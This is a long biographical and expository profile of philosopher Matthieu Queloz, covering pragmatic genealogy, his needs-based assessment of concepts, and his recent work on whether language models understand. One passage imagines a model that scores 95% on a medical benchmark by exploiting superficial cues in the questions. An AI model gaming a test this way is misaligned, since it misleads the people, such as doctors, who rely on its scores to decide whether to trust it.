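# Matthieu Queloz: his career, his philosophy and his turn to artificial intelligence

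## Education, posts and the path to writing on AI

Matthieu Queloz (born 1989; the z is silent) is a Swiss philosopher at the University of Bern. He studies why people came to have ideas such as truth, knowledge and liberty, and whether those ideas still serve them. Since about 2024 he has also written on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly on large language models (LLMs). Developers train these AI systems on text to predict the next word or word fragment, and then usually train them further to answer requests.

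A concept, such as truth or knowledge, is roughly what a person grasps in understanding the word for it, and it lets them sort cases and draw conclusions. Queloz studies concepts more often by asking what people need them for than by the common method of looking for definitions. His method, pragmatic genealogy, explains an idea by telling a story, part model and part history, of the practical needs that would lead people to develop it. He then turned to conceptual needs, which are the needs people have for a particular concept because of their concerns, capacities and circumstances. He also writes on the systematicity of thought, or how far a person's thoughts fit together coherently.

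Queloz's method partly explains why he writes about language models. If people have a concept because of their circumstances, then new circumstances, including new machines, can leave them with a concept that no longer serves its purpose. In the abstract of a talk from his time at Bern, Queloz applies this idea to the concept of an inventor, tracing the needs that shaped it from the economics of Venetian guilds through the Romantic idea of genius to corporate research departments. AI puts this concept under strain because a machine can now do much of the work. Queloz rejects both counting AI systems as inventors and continuing to require human intellectual labour where very little of it is left. He argues that the concept serves several purposes, and that it would be better to separate them than to use one word for them all. His argument is historical, and he could have made much the same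 kind of argument about an older technology.

The rest of the answer is a matter of chronology: which project he was working on, and when AI came into it.

### Zurich and Basel

Queloz's first listed publications were journalism. *Media and Outreach*, a list on his website, includes eleven short pieces for the newspaper *Basler Zeitung* from 2010 and 2011, several of them on art. In 2013 he wrote a five-part introduction to the theory of rationality for a science blog run by Basel students. It covered Bayes's theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence) and the base rate fallacy (judging a particular case while ignoring how common such cases are). The last part dealt with Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. He therefore knew some of the mathematics of uncertain reasoning a decade before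 he wrote about language models, though the blog can hardly be called a first step towards AI.

Queloz took an MA at the University of Zurich and then a doctorate at the University of Basel, according to the biography in The Portobello Bookshop's *Matthieu Queloz*. The University of Basel's *PD Dr. Matthieu Queloz* lists five tutorials he taught at Zurich between autumn 2013 and spring 2015. He taught four of them with the Wittgenstein scholar Joachim Schulte, three on Wittgenstein, including one on *On Certainty*, and one on Bertrand Russell. The fifth accompanied a seminar on Nietzsche, with an excursion to Sils Maria, the Alpine village where Nietzsche spent his summers.

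By spring 2016 he was teaching at Basel, where he and Deborah Mühlebach ran a seminar on "thick" concepts, such as cruelty or courage, which both describe and evaluate. A year later he taught Hume's *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. Hume and Nietzsche both feature prominently in his dissertation, *The Practical Origins of Ideas: Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse Engineering*, which is about philosophers who have explained ideas by telling stories of their origins, and about how such explanations work. In the acknowledgements of the resulting book, *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, Queloz (2021) says that Markus Wild, who leads the theoretical philosophy group at Basel, and Martin Kusch oversaw the dissertation.

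The book also builds on a series of articles, so much of its material was already in print. Philosophie.ch's *Matthieu Queloz* lists an article on Nietzsche's account of justice (2017), one on the English philosopher Bernard Williams (2018) and one on the "points" of concepts (2019). In December 2018, Basel's repository added another article by Queloz (2018), for the journal *Mind*, and filed it under Wild's group.

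After his doctorate, he stayed at Basel as a postdoctoral researcher and worked on the book. An Excellent Junior Researcher Grant from the Max Geldner Foundation funded his stay.

### Oxford and two prizes

He then spent three years at Oxford as a member of the Faculty of Philosophy and a Junior Research Fellow at Wolfson College. A Junior Research Fellowship is a fixed-term college post, mainly for research, for a scholar near the start of a career. *Lauener Prizes in Philosophy Awarded* (2022), a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, still placed him at Wolfson at the end of August 2022. On 2 November of that year, Queloz deposited his book in the University of Bern's repository as a contributor from Bern. If the three years ran without a break, they began around autumn 2019 and ended in autumn 2022.

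Oxford University Press published Queloz's *The Practical Origins of Ideas* in 2021 and made it free to read. That year he also wrote two shorter versions of its argument for general readers, one for the magazine *The Philosopher* and another, "Ideas that Work", for the online magazine *Aeon*.

Queloz then won two prizes. One was the Lauener Foundation's award for an up-and-coming philosopher. The foundation, established in 2003 under the will of the Bern philosopher Henri Lauener, also gives an award for a life's work in analytical philosophy. The Portobello Bookshop biography dates Queloz's award to 2020, while his own website dates it to 2022. The evidence favours 2022. The foundation's official list of winners, *Lauener Awards*, has him under that year and nobody under 2020, and the programme in Philosophie.ch's *Lauener Awards Ceremony* lists no winners between 2018 and 2022. At the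 ceremony in Bern on 25 August 2022, Markus Stepanians of the University of Bern gave the speech in praise of Queloz, and the American moral philosopher Susan Wolf received the award for a life's work. The foundation normally awards the prizes every two years, so a postponement might explain the 2020 date, but neither the list nor the programme mentions one.

The University of Basel awards the Amerbach Prize each year to a young academic for outstanding research, and its faculties take turns choosing the winner. The prize is a medal and 5,000 Swiss francs, according to the university's *Amerbach Prize*. In 2022 it was the turn of the Faculty of Humanities and Social Sciences, which proposed Queloz for his dissertation, by then already a book. The citation in the university's *Dies academicus 2022* (2022), the record of its annual celebration on 25 November, credits him with putting the tradition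 of philosophical genealogy since Nietzsche on a new foundation. It also praises the wit and precision of his writing and his support for younger researchers in seminars and workshops. Prize citations are usually generous, but this one is useful evidence of what he was known for at the end of 2022, and it does not mention AI.

### Bern

Queloz holds several titles at Bern. He is a *Privatdozent* (PD), an unsalaried academic standing that allows a scholar to teach at a university without holding a chair. It requires the *Habilitation*, a second and higher qualification after the doctorate. His funding comes from an Ambizione fellowship, which the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main public funder of research, gives to early-career researchers who want to run their own project at a Swiss university. His University of Bern staff page, *Dr. Matthieu Queloz*, lists him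 as a postdoctoral research fellow. Basel also lists him as a *Lehrbeauftragter*, a lecturer engaged to teach particular courses.

The staff page gives the title of his project as "The Rationales and Risks of Systematization", and the subtitle describes it as a pragmatic account of when to systematize thought, which means working a collection of beliefs or principles into an orderly whole. The title suggests that there are both reasons to do this and risks in doing it, whereas philosophers have often treated it as an obvious good. Neither the title nor the subtitle mentions AI.

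While at Bern, Queloz also produced two books, which Oxford University Press published in 2025. *The Ethics of Conceptualization* is about how to judge concepts by the needs they meet. *Bernard Williams on Philosophy and History* is a volume of essays he edited with Marcel van Ackeren.

### The turn to AI

Two short self-descriptions from 2024 show fairly closely when Queloz turned to AI. In a profile online by May of that year on the philosophy index PhilPapers, he says that he works on the ethics of conceptualization and "the genealogy of systematic thought". He also lists many other interests, including the theory of functions in biology and philosophers from Hume to Isaiah Berlin, but not AI. By July, a different text on PhilPeople, the index's companion directory of philosophers, included the sentence "My current project is about AI and the systematicity of thought."

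Neither text is dated, but their descriptions of his then forthcoming book, *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, show that the PhilPeople version, which includes AI, is the later one. The PhilPapers version gives the subtitle "A Needs-Based Approach", which he later dropped, while the PhilPeople version lists the book as in press with the subtitle under which it appeared. The later text also has a different emphasis. Its list of fields begins with the philosophy of mind, language and action, while the earlier list begins with metaphilosophy, the study of philosophy's own methods.

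Queloz's work on systematic thought seems to have led him to AI. He already had funding to ask when thought ought to be systematic, and around the first half of 2024 he began to apply that question to machines. This sequence is well documented, but nothing in the project's title suggests that he planned it when he applied for the fellowship.

Publications soon followed. In 2025 the journal *Minds and Machines* published his "Explainability through Systematicity", on what it would take for an AI system's outputs to be coherent enough to be explained. Machine-learning researchers have taken some notice, and the paper *Neural Computers* (2026) lists the article in its references among papers on language models and program-writing networks. He also wrote a long article in German for the journal *meta(φ)*, titled in translation "No Safety Net of Truth: Why Normativity Remains Difficult for LLMs".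 Normativity here means questions of what one ought to do or think, as opposed to questions of fact.

In a third piece, "Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models", Queloz and Pierre Beckmann ask whether the inner workings of LLMs amount to a kind of understanding. The paper was in circulation by July 2025, when a Japanese series of commentaries on AI papers devoted an episode to it. It reached its largest audience on 14 January 2026, when the video series *AI Explained* featured it in an episode that had drawn 105,000 views by Queloz's count. An Italian series followed five days later with 20,000. Far fewer people will have read the paper than watched these videos, but the attention is still unusual for a philosopher whose earlier readers came to him for his work on Hume and Nietzsche.

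In December 2025, Daily Nous' *Large Grant for Artificial Cognition Project* reported that the SNSF had awarded Queloz 1,619,334 Swiss francs, a little over two million US dollars. In the project, "How We Need to Think about Artificial Cognition", he will study how far people should describe AI systems in terms such as "understanding" and "reasoning". It runs from 2027 to 2032, and part of the money will pay for postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students to work under him. His is the only philosophy project among the 41 on the SNSF's list of grants approved in that round, which covered all disciplines.

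The award is an SNSF Starting Grant. According to the University of Basel (2022), the scheme's 2022 call stood in for the European Research Council's grants of the same name, because Switzerland was outside the European Union's research programme. The scheme also replaced Eccellenza, an older Swiss scheme for researchers on their way to a permanent chair. This is probably why the grant brings Queloz a new position as well as funding. He writes on his website that he will hold an SNSF Professorship as of 2027.

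Queloz comes closest to explaining his turn to AI on the same website. He says that one of his main interests is how people should judge their concepts, and when they should stretch them to new cases, as society and technology change. AI is an obvious example of such a change, and the talk on inventors shows how he would handle it. But this interest covers much besides AI, and he does not say what prompted him to take up language models in particular or why he did so in 2024.

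By 2026 the local press associated him with AI. On 4 April the Bern news outlet *Hauptstadt* published an interview with him under the headline "Unser Mensch bei den Maschinen" (roughly, "Our human among the machines"). In late 2026 he was still a Privatdozent and Ambizione Fellow at Bern, with the professorship due to begin in the new year.

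## Explaining ideas by the needs they met: Hume, Nietzsche and Williams

Most of *The Practical Origins of Ideas* is about five philosophers who, Queloz argues, used pragmatic genealogy before he did: David Hume, the young Friedrich Nietzsche, Edward Craig, Bernard Williams and Miranda Fricker.

Williams prompted Queloz's work on this subject. In *Defending Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse-Engineering*, a reply to critics in the journal *Analysis*, Queloz (2024) recalls being puzzled by Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Williams was known for arguing that philosophy needs history, yet he opens his account of the value of truth in an imaginary community with no history, then switches abruptly to ancient Greece. Queloz wrote his book to work out why anyone would combine the two.

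### How the method works

A pragmatic genealogy starts in a state of nature, an imagined simple community with only the most general human needs. The philosopher guesses at the point of an idea, then builds a model in which those needs create a problem that a very simple form of the idea would solve. In the chapter *When Genealogy Is Called For*, Queloz admits that the guess can look arbitrary at this stage. It is justified by how much the rest of the story explains.

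The philosopher then makes the model more realistic. The simple solution usually creates new problems, so people develop the idea further. Next, the philosopher draws on the work of historians to add needs that arose only in particular societies. New forms of the idea can develop alongside the old ones, which helps to explain why our concepts are so untidy. The model is finished when it sufficiently resembles the idea people actually have.

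The imaginary community is useful for three reasons. In his summary of the book, Queloz points out that every society we know of already had some of these ideas, so no document records how they began. Some of the things these ideas do for us are also so familiar that we overlook them. And a philosopher can change a model in ways that nobody can change history, for example by removing the scarcity of goods to see whether rules about property would still have a point.

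The last step is to ask whether the genealogy should make us more or less confident in the idea. Queloz thinks the answer depends on what the listener cares about. Someone who cares about the need has a reason to keep the idea that meets it, but someone who rejects the need, such as a ruling group's need to keep everyone else obedient, has a reason to give the idea up.

### Williams on truthfulness

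Williams imagines people who need information about their surroundings but can't be everywhere at once. In a passage from the book quoted in Misak's *The Standards Problem in Conceptual Engineering* (2024), Queloz describes one person at the top of a tree who can see predators coming and another who knows what happened on the ground yesterday. Both do better by pooling what they know.

Pooling works only if people have two traits, accuracy (taking trouble to get their beliefs right) and sincerity (saying what they believe).

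If everyone valued these traits purely as a means to getting information, someone who found a good patch of berries would do best by keeping quiet about it while listening to what everyone else had found. Checking a rumour before passing it on takes effort and mostly benefits other people. Since everyone is in the same position, everyone would have a reason to leave the work to others. The shared information would then get worse, and people would lose the benefit that gave them a reason to be truthful. The community can keep that benefit only if most of its members value accuracy and sincerity for their own sake, and so tell the truth even when they gain nothing by it.

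But people cannot value something for its own sake just because doing so would be useful. Prescott-Couch (2024), in *The Philosopher as Reverse-Engineer*, sets out the two conditions that, on Queloz's reading, Williams thinks are together enough to make something good in itself. The first is that basic human purposes require, or nearly require, people to treat it as good in itself. The second is that people can do so coherently, given everything else they value. In a society built on honour, people might make sense of sincerity by thinking of lying as shameful. A follower of Kant would say that a liar fails to respect the listener.

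Williams needs real history here because the state of nature shows that people must find some way of valuing truth, but not which way. In Queloz's account, the Greeks, the Romantics and twentieth-century critics of injustice each turned the basic virtue into a more demanding ideal. *Truth and Truthfulness*, a Metapsychology review of Williams's book, mentions a chapter on how accuracy developed, in which Williams suggests that the modern way of thinking about the past differs radically from an earlier one.

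Williams writes for people who already value truth but have begun to suspect that doing so is superstition, or that everything comes down to power. They depend on other people's information as much as anyone in the state of nature does. If they accept the story, they can go on valuing truth without embarrassment.

Queloz says that truthfulness has self-effacing functionality, the property of a practice that is useful only if people engage in it for reasons other than its usefulness. His full definition has four conditions:

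- The practice makes a useful difference to the lives of the people who engage in it.
- Their motives do not depend on its being useful in the case at hand.
- It would be unstable or ineffective if their motives did depend on that.
- They have these independent motives because the practice would not work without them.

Queuing does not meet this definition. People queue because it is a sensible way to decide who goes next, and it works well when everybody knows that. A practice that benefits a few at the expense of the rest, and would collapse once the rest noticed, does not meet it either. By contrast, someone who learns what truthfulness is for can remain truthful, perhaps with more conviction than before.

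### Is the story necessary?

In *The Practical Origins of Ideas, by Matthieu Queloz*, a review for the journal *Mind*, Hannon doubts that anyone needs a state of nature to see this, since we can simply say that truthfulness would be unstable if people valued it only as a means, and that valuing it for its own sake is therefore useful. Prescott-Couch agrees, noting that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have long argued that people sometimes get better results by not aiming at them, and rarely use stories about a state of nature to make the point.

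Queloz had anticipated something like this. He argues that we cannot tell from people's actual behaviour alone what would happen if their motives were different. We have to imagine a version of the practice in which everyone's motives are purely instrumental, and see it fail. That is true, but Hannon's version describes this imagined case in one sentence. For truthfulness, at least, the story seems to be a vivid way of making a point that we could make without it.

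Queloz has a stronger case with practices that have acquired many purposes over time. His example, which he takes from Nietzsche, is punishment. People have used it to deter, to take revenge and for much else, and no single case shows what it is really for. Instead of genealogy, Fricker now prefers to start from one typical case of a practice and explain the others as variations on it. For blame, she starts with a person who tells a wrongdoer that they are at fault. With punishment it is hard to know which case to pick, whereas a genealogist can construct a simple version and add the other purposes one at a time.

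Even here, Prescott-Couch has a counterexample in Charles Beitz's account of what the concept of human rights does in a world of nation-states and international organisations. Beitz, a political philosopher, handles several local purposes without a state of nature. But Queloz claims only that genealogy lets us explain more in such cases, not that we cannot do without it. To test this claim, someone would have to add a genealogy to an account like Beitz's and see whether it explained more.

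### Hume on property

For Queloz, the first full pragmatic genealogy is Hume's account of justice in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. By justice Hume mostly means respect for property, promises and government. In the passage reprinted as *Justice and Property*, he observes that other people can take our possessions and make full use of them, unlike our peace of mind or bodily strengths. Possessions are also scarce, and human generosity is limited. People remedy the resulting constant insecurity with a convention of leaving one another in possession of what they have. Hume calls justice an artificial virtue because it depends on such conventions and not on natural feeling alone. On Queloz's reading, justice is also self-effacing, because the convention is secure only if people come to care about justice for its own sake.

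Peter Kail (2021), reviewing the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, thinks Queloz has misread Hume. Queloz relies on a line in which Hume calls the state of nature "a mere philosophical fiction". Kail replies that Hume means Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, a condition of war and violence, which Hume rejects. Hume's own story starts with families, held together by sexual attraction and affection for children, and he means it as a plausible guess about how people really lived before there was property. That would make it a causal hypothesis and not a model. Kail adds that Queloz's emphasis on needs leaves out much of the psychology Hume relies on, including sympathy.

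Kail's reading of that line seems more natural. Queloz may also have changed his position. The abstract of his chapter on Hume, *Ideas as Remedies to Inconveniences* (2021), distinguishes Hume from the writers of conjectural history, the eighteenth-century genre of educated guesses about how institutions began. In his 2024 reply to other critics, Queloz says that Hume had a genuinely historical interest in origins too remote to be documented. The two claims are compatible, because a fictional model can help answer a historical question. But together they leave Kail and Queloz much less to disagree about.

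Prescott-Couch makes a different objection, that Hume explains only what justice is for. Almost any agreed set of rules would reduce fighting over property, so we cannot use the genealogy to work out which rules are just, which is what most people arguing about justice want to know. Queloz replies that he is trying to explain why we have anything like the concept, and that genealogy is not meant to replace analysing what concepts contain. This is a fair answer, though it makes the method less useful to anyone who has to choose between two theories of justice.

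### Nietzsche before the *Genealogy*

Queloz is more interested in what Nietzsche wrote in the 1870s, as a professor at Basel, than in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). In that later book, Nietzsche attacks Christian morality by tracing it to the resentment of the weak, and many readers have concluded that the point of a genealogy is to discredit something.

In *Human, All Too Human* (1878), Nietzsche traces justice to bargains between parties of roughly equal power, who would both lose by fighting. Over generations people forgot this motive and came to admire just actions as selfless. He gives truthfulness a similarly humble origin in people's need to avoid being harmed by the deceptions of those they live with. Neither account discredits the virtue, since each identifies a good practical reason to have it, without appealing to God or to a special moral sense. On Queloz's reading, Nietzsche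 thinks the danger lies in taking a useful trait too far.

Queloz reads part of the later book as Nietzsche's criticism of his own earlier work. Nietzsche attacks what he calls "English" genealogists for assuming that human needs never change and that a practice still serves the purpose it began with. Queloz accepts the criticism and treats it as a reason to add history to the model.

Kail and Hannon doubt that even the early Nietzsche was building models. Hannon points out that he writes about the "original" motive for justice, which sounds like a claim about what happened. Kail adds that important parts of the later book do not fit the pattern, since it is hard to see what need bad conscience was supposed to meet. Both would keep the word "genealogy" for accounts of real causes and call the other kind state-of-nature stories. Queloz rejects this sharp division because his main claim is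 that one method can include both.

### Craig and Fricker

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Craig argues that any community that shares information will need a way to pick out good informants, and that a concept for doing this would be much like our concept of knowledge. Fricker adds prejudice to Craig's model. If listeners disbelieve some speakers because of the group they belong to, the community loses information, so it needs the virtue of testimonial justice, the habit of correcting for such prejudice.

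Hannon questions whether Craig or Fricker belongs in the tradition. People could use the concept of knowledge while fully aware of what it is for, so nothing in Craig's story seems self-effacing. Fricker is recommending a virtue that is still too rare, whereas the others explain ideas that are everywhere. Queloz agrees that his five philosophers put their stories to different uses, and says he treated them as data and looked for what they had in common. That seems reasonable, but it makes the tradition fairly loose.

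### Origins and worth

All these stories face the objection that they rest on the genetic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that something is good or bad now because of how it began. For example, chemistry grew partly out of alchemy, but that is no reason to doubt chemistry.

Queloz replies that the support comes from needs we still have. Truthfulness deserves our confidence because we still rely on what other people tell us, and if we stopped, the story would no longer support it. Prescott-Couch thinks the objection hardly arises, since a state-of-nature story often contains no information about actual origins, so we have nothing to draw a bad inference from.

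This relies heavily on needs, and Misak asks how we should decide which ones count. Some people think a country needs a homogeneous population, while others think this is a dangerous mistake. She finds several possible standards in the book, from needs that nobody can deny to standards that hold only within one way of life, and cannot tell which Queloz uses. Her own answer, which she takes from the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, is that anyone who asserts something is aiming at the truth, and is therefore committed to taking evidence and other people's experience seriously.

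Queloz's answer is more modest. He treats a genealogist's claim that "we" value something as an invitation, which the reader can decline. He is not trying to convert people who care nothing for morality, and he accepts that Hume's defence of justice is addressed to people who already value justice. This deals with the genetic fallacy but does little to resolve Misak's hard cases. If two groups start from different needs, a genealogy can help only if it traces those needs back to one they share. In his next book, Queloz returned to the question of how to judge concepts by needs.

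### Fiction and real practices

Another fair question is how a story about people who never existed could explain what real people do. Queloz compares the state of nature to a scientific model, which leaves things out or distorts them so that we can see how the rest fits together. He borrows an illustration from Wittgenstein. By gradually turning an ellipse into a circle, we can show how the two shapes are related without suggesting that any actual circle started out as an ellipse. Similarly, a genealogy can show how a practice is related to a need while leaving open how the practice arose.

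To explain how the practice actually arose, we need the extra premise that people developed or kept it at least partly because it met the need. Prescott-Couch accepts that this is sometimes true, but he points out that a need causes nothing if no person or institution responds to it. For example, people have presumably needed Fricker's testimonial justice for as long as there has been prejudice, but mostly have not developed it. So the model gives us a hypothesis, which we need historical evidence to confirm.

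Roth (2024), in *Made or Found?*, thinks the method has too little history in it. As Queloz summarises the criticism, "origins" in the book's title suggests an interest in the past, but the subtitle describes genealogy as "conceptual reverse-engineering", working out what a concept is for. Roth takes this to mean looking only at present concepts and needs that never change. Queloz replies that such an approach is closer to conceptual engineering, the project of designing better concepts, and that his method brings in history once the simple model is in place. He concedes that many passages invite Roth's reading. Most writers on genealogy at the time treated it as a kind of history, and he may have tried too hard to move the discussion away from that.

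### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose you decide not to lie to a friend because societies share information better when people are truthful. You have done the right thing, but your friend might reasonably feel that you have missed the point. Usefulness seems to be the wrong kind of reason for valuing truth. Queloz (2018) begins *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* with this puzzle. It is especially awkward for Williams, a leading critic of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being.

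His solution is to separate reasons for concept use, which are reasons to adopt, keep or abandon a concept, from the reasons a concept gives us once we use it. The two kinds do not compete, because they are reasons for different things. The usefulness of truthfulness, for example, is a reason to go on valuing truth, but it is not a further reason to be honest with your friend, since valuing truth already gives you reasons for that.

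Prescott-Couch objects that even if nobody thinks about usefulness from day to day, the theory still seems to imply that most things ultimately matter only because they are useful. He also asks us to imagine a community that values prayer to Jesus for its own sake. This belief fits with everything else its members think, and without it their society would fall into selfishness and conflict. Williams's two conditions both seem to hold, but it does not follow that prayer is good in itself, since that surely depends partly on whether Jesus hears it.

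Queloz answers the first point well by saying that the needs in a genealogy can come from anything people care about, not only from survival and cooperation. His answer to the prayer example is weaker. He says that we can judge what is really valuable only from within our own values, and that we can reject another culture's values from there. But the members of the praying community could say the same about us. The best defence is probably Williams's requirement that people be able to value the thing coherently. A community that came to doubt that anyone heard its prayers might no longer be able to value them in the same way, while it is hard to think of a discovery that would similarly undermine the value of truth.

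### The 2025 volume on Williams

*Bernard Williams on Philosophy and History*, which Queloz co-edited, covers Williams's work on figures from Homer to Wittgenstein and his later turn towards history, as well as his genealogy. According to Queloz's website, the book explores several connections that Williams saw between philosophy and history. Williams thought that philosophy, unlike science, cannot ignore its own past, and that philosophers need history even to understand the concepts they use now. He also thought that anyone who studies the past has to acknowledge how different it was.

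That last idea fits awkwardly with a state of nature in which everyone has the same timeless needs, and it helps explain why Williams did not stop there. It also made him cautious about the future. In his 2024 reply, Queloz says that Williams dismissed the idea of choosing new concepts for how they would help us to live. In Williams's view, we can tell whether a concept has helped only after we have lived with it.

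## Judging concepts by what we need them for, including concepts applied to AI

Williams doubted that anyone could pick out good concepts in advance. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz (2025) is more hopeful. He thinks we can judge our concepts now, and replace some of them, by working out what we need them for.

Queloz starts from the claim that people's concepts affect which reasons they respond to. Someone who thinks in terms of blasphemy may find in a joke a reason to condemn the person who told it, a reason that someone without the concept would miss even after noticing everything else about the joke. Queloz concentrates on thick concepts like this one because they constrain their users so much. Observation largely settles whether they apply, and anyone who applies them has already accepted an evaluation. Governments can exploit this. If a regime gets its citizens to think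 of legitimacy in terms of criteria it is sure to meet, it does not need to persuade them that it is legitimate, because they will check the criteria and reach that conclusion themselves.

His next premise is that we could use other concepts. Societies differ a great deal over concepts like chivalry and kitsch, and people can live without them. The premise is less obvious for very general concepts such as good and right, which people almost inevitably come to use, or for the concepts of physics, which we might think are correct because they match the structure of nature.

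If there are alternatives to our concepts, we can ask why we should use the ones we have. Proving that a joke was blasphemous won't help someone who wonders whether to think in terms of blasphemy at all. That person wants a reason to use the concept, which Queloz calls a reason for reasons.

Philosophers have often looked for such reasons in something timeless, such as universal reason or the mind of God. Queloz tries to do without such foundations and doubts that they would be desirable. He also resists two common reactions to losing them. Some people conclude that no concept deserves more confidence than any other, while others accept whatever concepts they have inherited because these are coherent or have adapted to their way of life. Neither reaction lets us criticise one concept while keeping related ones. Judging concepts by our needs does, because we may need one inherited concept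 and not another.

### Finding the need

Queloz compares a conceptual need to the need for a scholarship. A student needs a scholarship only because of her concerns (she wants to study), her capacities (she cannot afford to) and her circumstances (she lives where studying costs money). If any of these changed, she might no longer need it.

To find the needs behind our own concepts, we have to look at them much as an anthropologist would look at a foreign people's concepts, while still using them ourselves. Queloz calls this the autoethnographic stance. In *Needs of the Mind*, Queloz (2026) describes an analytic tool for finding these needs, the "need matrix", which sets out how concerns, capacities and circumstances combine to produce a need. He illustrates it with privacy. A simple version might list a concern (people want some control over what others know about them), a limited capacity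 (they cannot keep track of who is watching) and a circumstance (they live among devices that record what they do). A concept of privacy from a time when the main threat was a nosy neighbour may not meet the resulting need.

Queloz starts from needs, rather than from people's goals or what their concepts already do, partly because people can have a need without knowing it. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, its victims lacked a good way to make sense of what was happening to them. Few of them can have had the goal of acquiring that concept, and there was no existing concept whose function they could study. Queloz also thinks that starting from needs is better suited to periods of rapid change, because studying functions teaches us mostly about the past. This is a real change from pragmatic genealogy, which looks backwards.

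### Liberty and the voluntary

Small differences between concepts can matter a good deal in practice. Queloz's example is liberty. On one conception, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner prefer to say that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily. A slave whose master always leaves him alone is free in the first sense but not in the second. The same difference matters when a company collects detailed personal data about millions of people and never uses it against them. They have lost no liberty if liberty is non-interference, but they have lost some if it is non-domination, because they now depend on the company's goodwill.

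This seems to favour non-domination, at least for people worried about data. But because Pettit and Skinner's conception counts only arbitrary power as a threat to liberty, it may hide what people lose when a government interferes with them for good reasons and within proper limits.

Queloz develops this point through a debate between Williams and the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin wanted to define liberty and equality so that they would not conflict. Williams thought that we probably could not do this and should not try. In "The Dworkin–Williams Debate", an article he reworked for the book, Queloz draws attention to the people who lose political decisions. Suppose a majority raises taxes to pay for schools. If liberty by definition excludes anything a just state may take, those who voted against the tax are simply confused if they say that it reduces their liberty. A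 concept of liberty that can conflict with equality lets them state their loss, and lets the winners acknowledge it while still thinking the tax worthwhile. Both sides need such a concept if the winners want the losers to keep accepting the system.

Queloz thinks that conflict, vagueness and superficiality, which philosophers usually treat as defects in a concept, are sometimes advantages. Another of his examples is the concept of voluntary action. In everyday life and in law, we ask roughly whether someone meant to do what they did and was in a normal state of mind. This concept is superficial because it leaves aside whether they ultimately controlled the character and desires that led them to act. It still helps us treat people fairly and lets them know what they can expect to be held responsible for. Many philosophers have tried to deepen it, but if we demanded ultimate control, we might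 find that nobody ever acts voluntarily, and the concept would no longer separate the cases we wanted it to.

Queloz suspects that theorists deepen the idea because they want blame to be perfectly fair, and so adjust their account of human psychology until it provides what morality demands. He calls this kind of adjustment conceptual gerrymandering, by analogy with redrawing electoral boundaries to get the result one wants. Useful clarification also changes a concept, often by making it more precise, so we have to tell the two apart by asking whether the people who use the concept need the change, not by how tidy the result is. Scientists often need more precision because they already aim at consistent and exact theories. In politics or ordinary moral life, we need a further argument to show that anyone does.

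### Whose needs?

Misak's objection that people disagree about which needs count also applies here. As with a genealogy, part of the answer is that which needs count depends on what the listener cares about. For example, a regime's need to stay in power gives its citizens no reason to accept a definition of legitimacy that suits the regime.

Queloz can now say more about disagreement than in the earlier book. The liberty case shows how opponents with different concerns might need the same concept, because they have to live under the same government. People can also make mistakes about their needs that evidence can correct, since those needs depend partly on their capacities and circumstances.

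These replies work best when the winners care about the losers' consent. A majority that didn't care would have much less need for a concept of liberty that helps it recognise what the losers have lost, and Queloz would have to criticise the majority's concerns as well as its concepts. Those concerns may be the right thing to argue about, but then a needs-based approach settles fewer disputes than it first seems to.

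Queloz criticizes Pettit's conception of liberty in the book, but Pettit calls the book "a major contribution to a growing research program" in an endorsement on Queloz's website. Endorsements are meant to praise, so this is weak evidence of the book's merits, though it suggests that Pettit found the treatment of his view fair.

### Do we need to say that machines understand?

Queloz's coming project on artificial cognition starts from the view that we need words such as "understand" and "reason" to decide when to trust a machine. But these words carry assumptions that may not be true of AI systems, for example that whatever understands also has experiences and rational autonomy. He plans to work out what the concepts do for us, keep the parts needed for that, and drop the rest. His three case studies are concept formation, understanding and reasoning.

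When Daily Nous described the project, one reader commented that its conclusion was "already baked in", because the project was looking for a way to describe AI without making it sound conscious. The philosopher Patrick Lin replied that there are compelling reasons to think today's systems are not conscious, so this was more a premise than a conclusion. That seems right, but if so, the project will have little to offer anyone who thinks the question is open. The project also assumes that we need such words for machines at all, which is at least as disputable.

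Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, a manuscript from September, argue for it with the example of a doctor who has asked an AI model about a puzzling patient. She must decide whether to trust its diagnosis, and she would like to do so without asking what it understands. She could describe the model mathematically, as a function from text to the probabilities of possible next words, but that description is just as accurate when the diagnosis is absurd. She could look at test scores, but two models could both score 95% on a medical benchmark even if one had learned how diseases work and the other exploited superficial cues in the questions. She could ask how the model has done with similar patients, but which patients are similar depends on what disease this one has, which she is still trying to find out.

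So she has to ask how the model arrived at its answer. Is it sensitive to what causes what? Would it still be right if the details changed? Does its diagnosis fit with its treatment advice? Philosophers have proposed each of these qualities as an account of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who tries to tell trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones without the concept of understanding will end up reintroducing it "in all but name".

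But doctors do trust some things without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, because it had a good record. The argument is therefore stronger for unusual cases like this patient than for routine ones. It also supports the need for a distinction more strongly than the need for a particular word. Someone who fears that "understands" will make people think of machines as conscious could say "tracks the structure of the disease" instead. Queloz and Beckmann more or less allow for this. By the standards of Queloz's book, the remaining choice of words should depend on who will hear them and what they will infer.

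### Evidence from inside the models

Whether a model understands anything in this sense depends on what happens inside it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal computations produce a neural network's behaviour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) combines findings from this research with the old philosophical idea that understanding consists in seeing connections. It distinguishes three tiers: conceptual understanding, which connects the many appearances of one thing; state-of-the-world understanding, which captures factual connections between things; and principled understanding, which connects many facts under a rule.

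Their main example of conceptual understanding is a result about Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, that Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. At each stage of processing, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. The model seems to represent things by directions in this space, which researchers call features. The further the point lies in a direction, the more strongly the model represents the corresponding thing.

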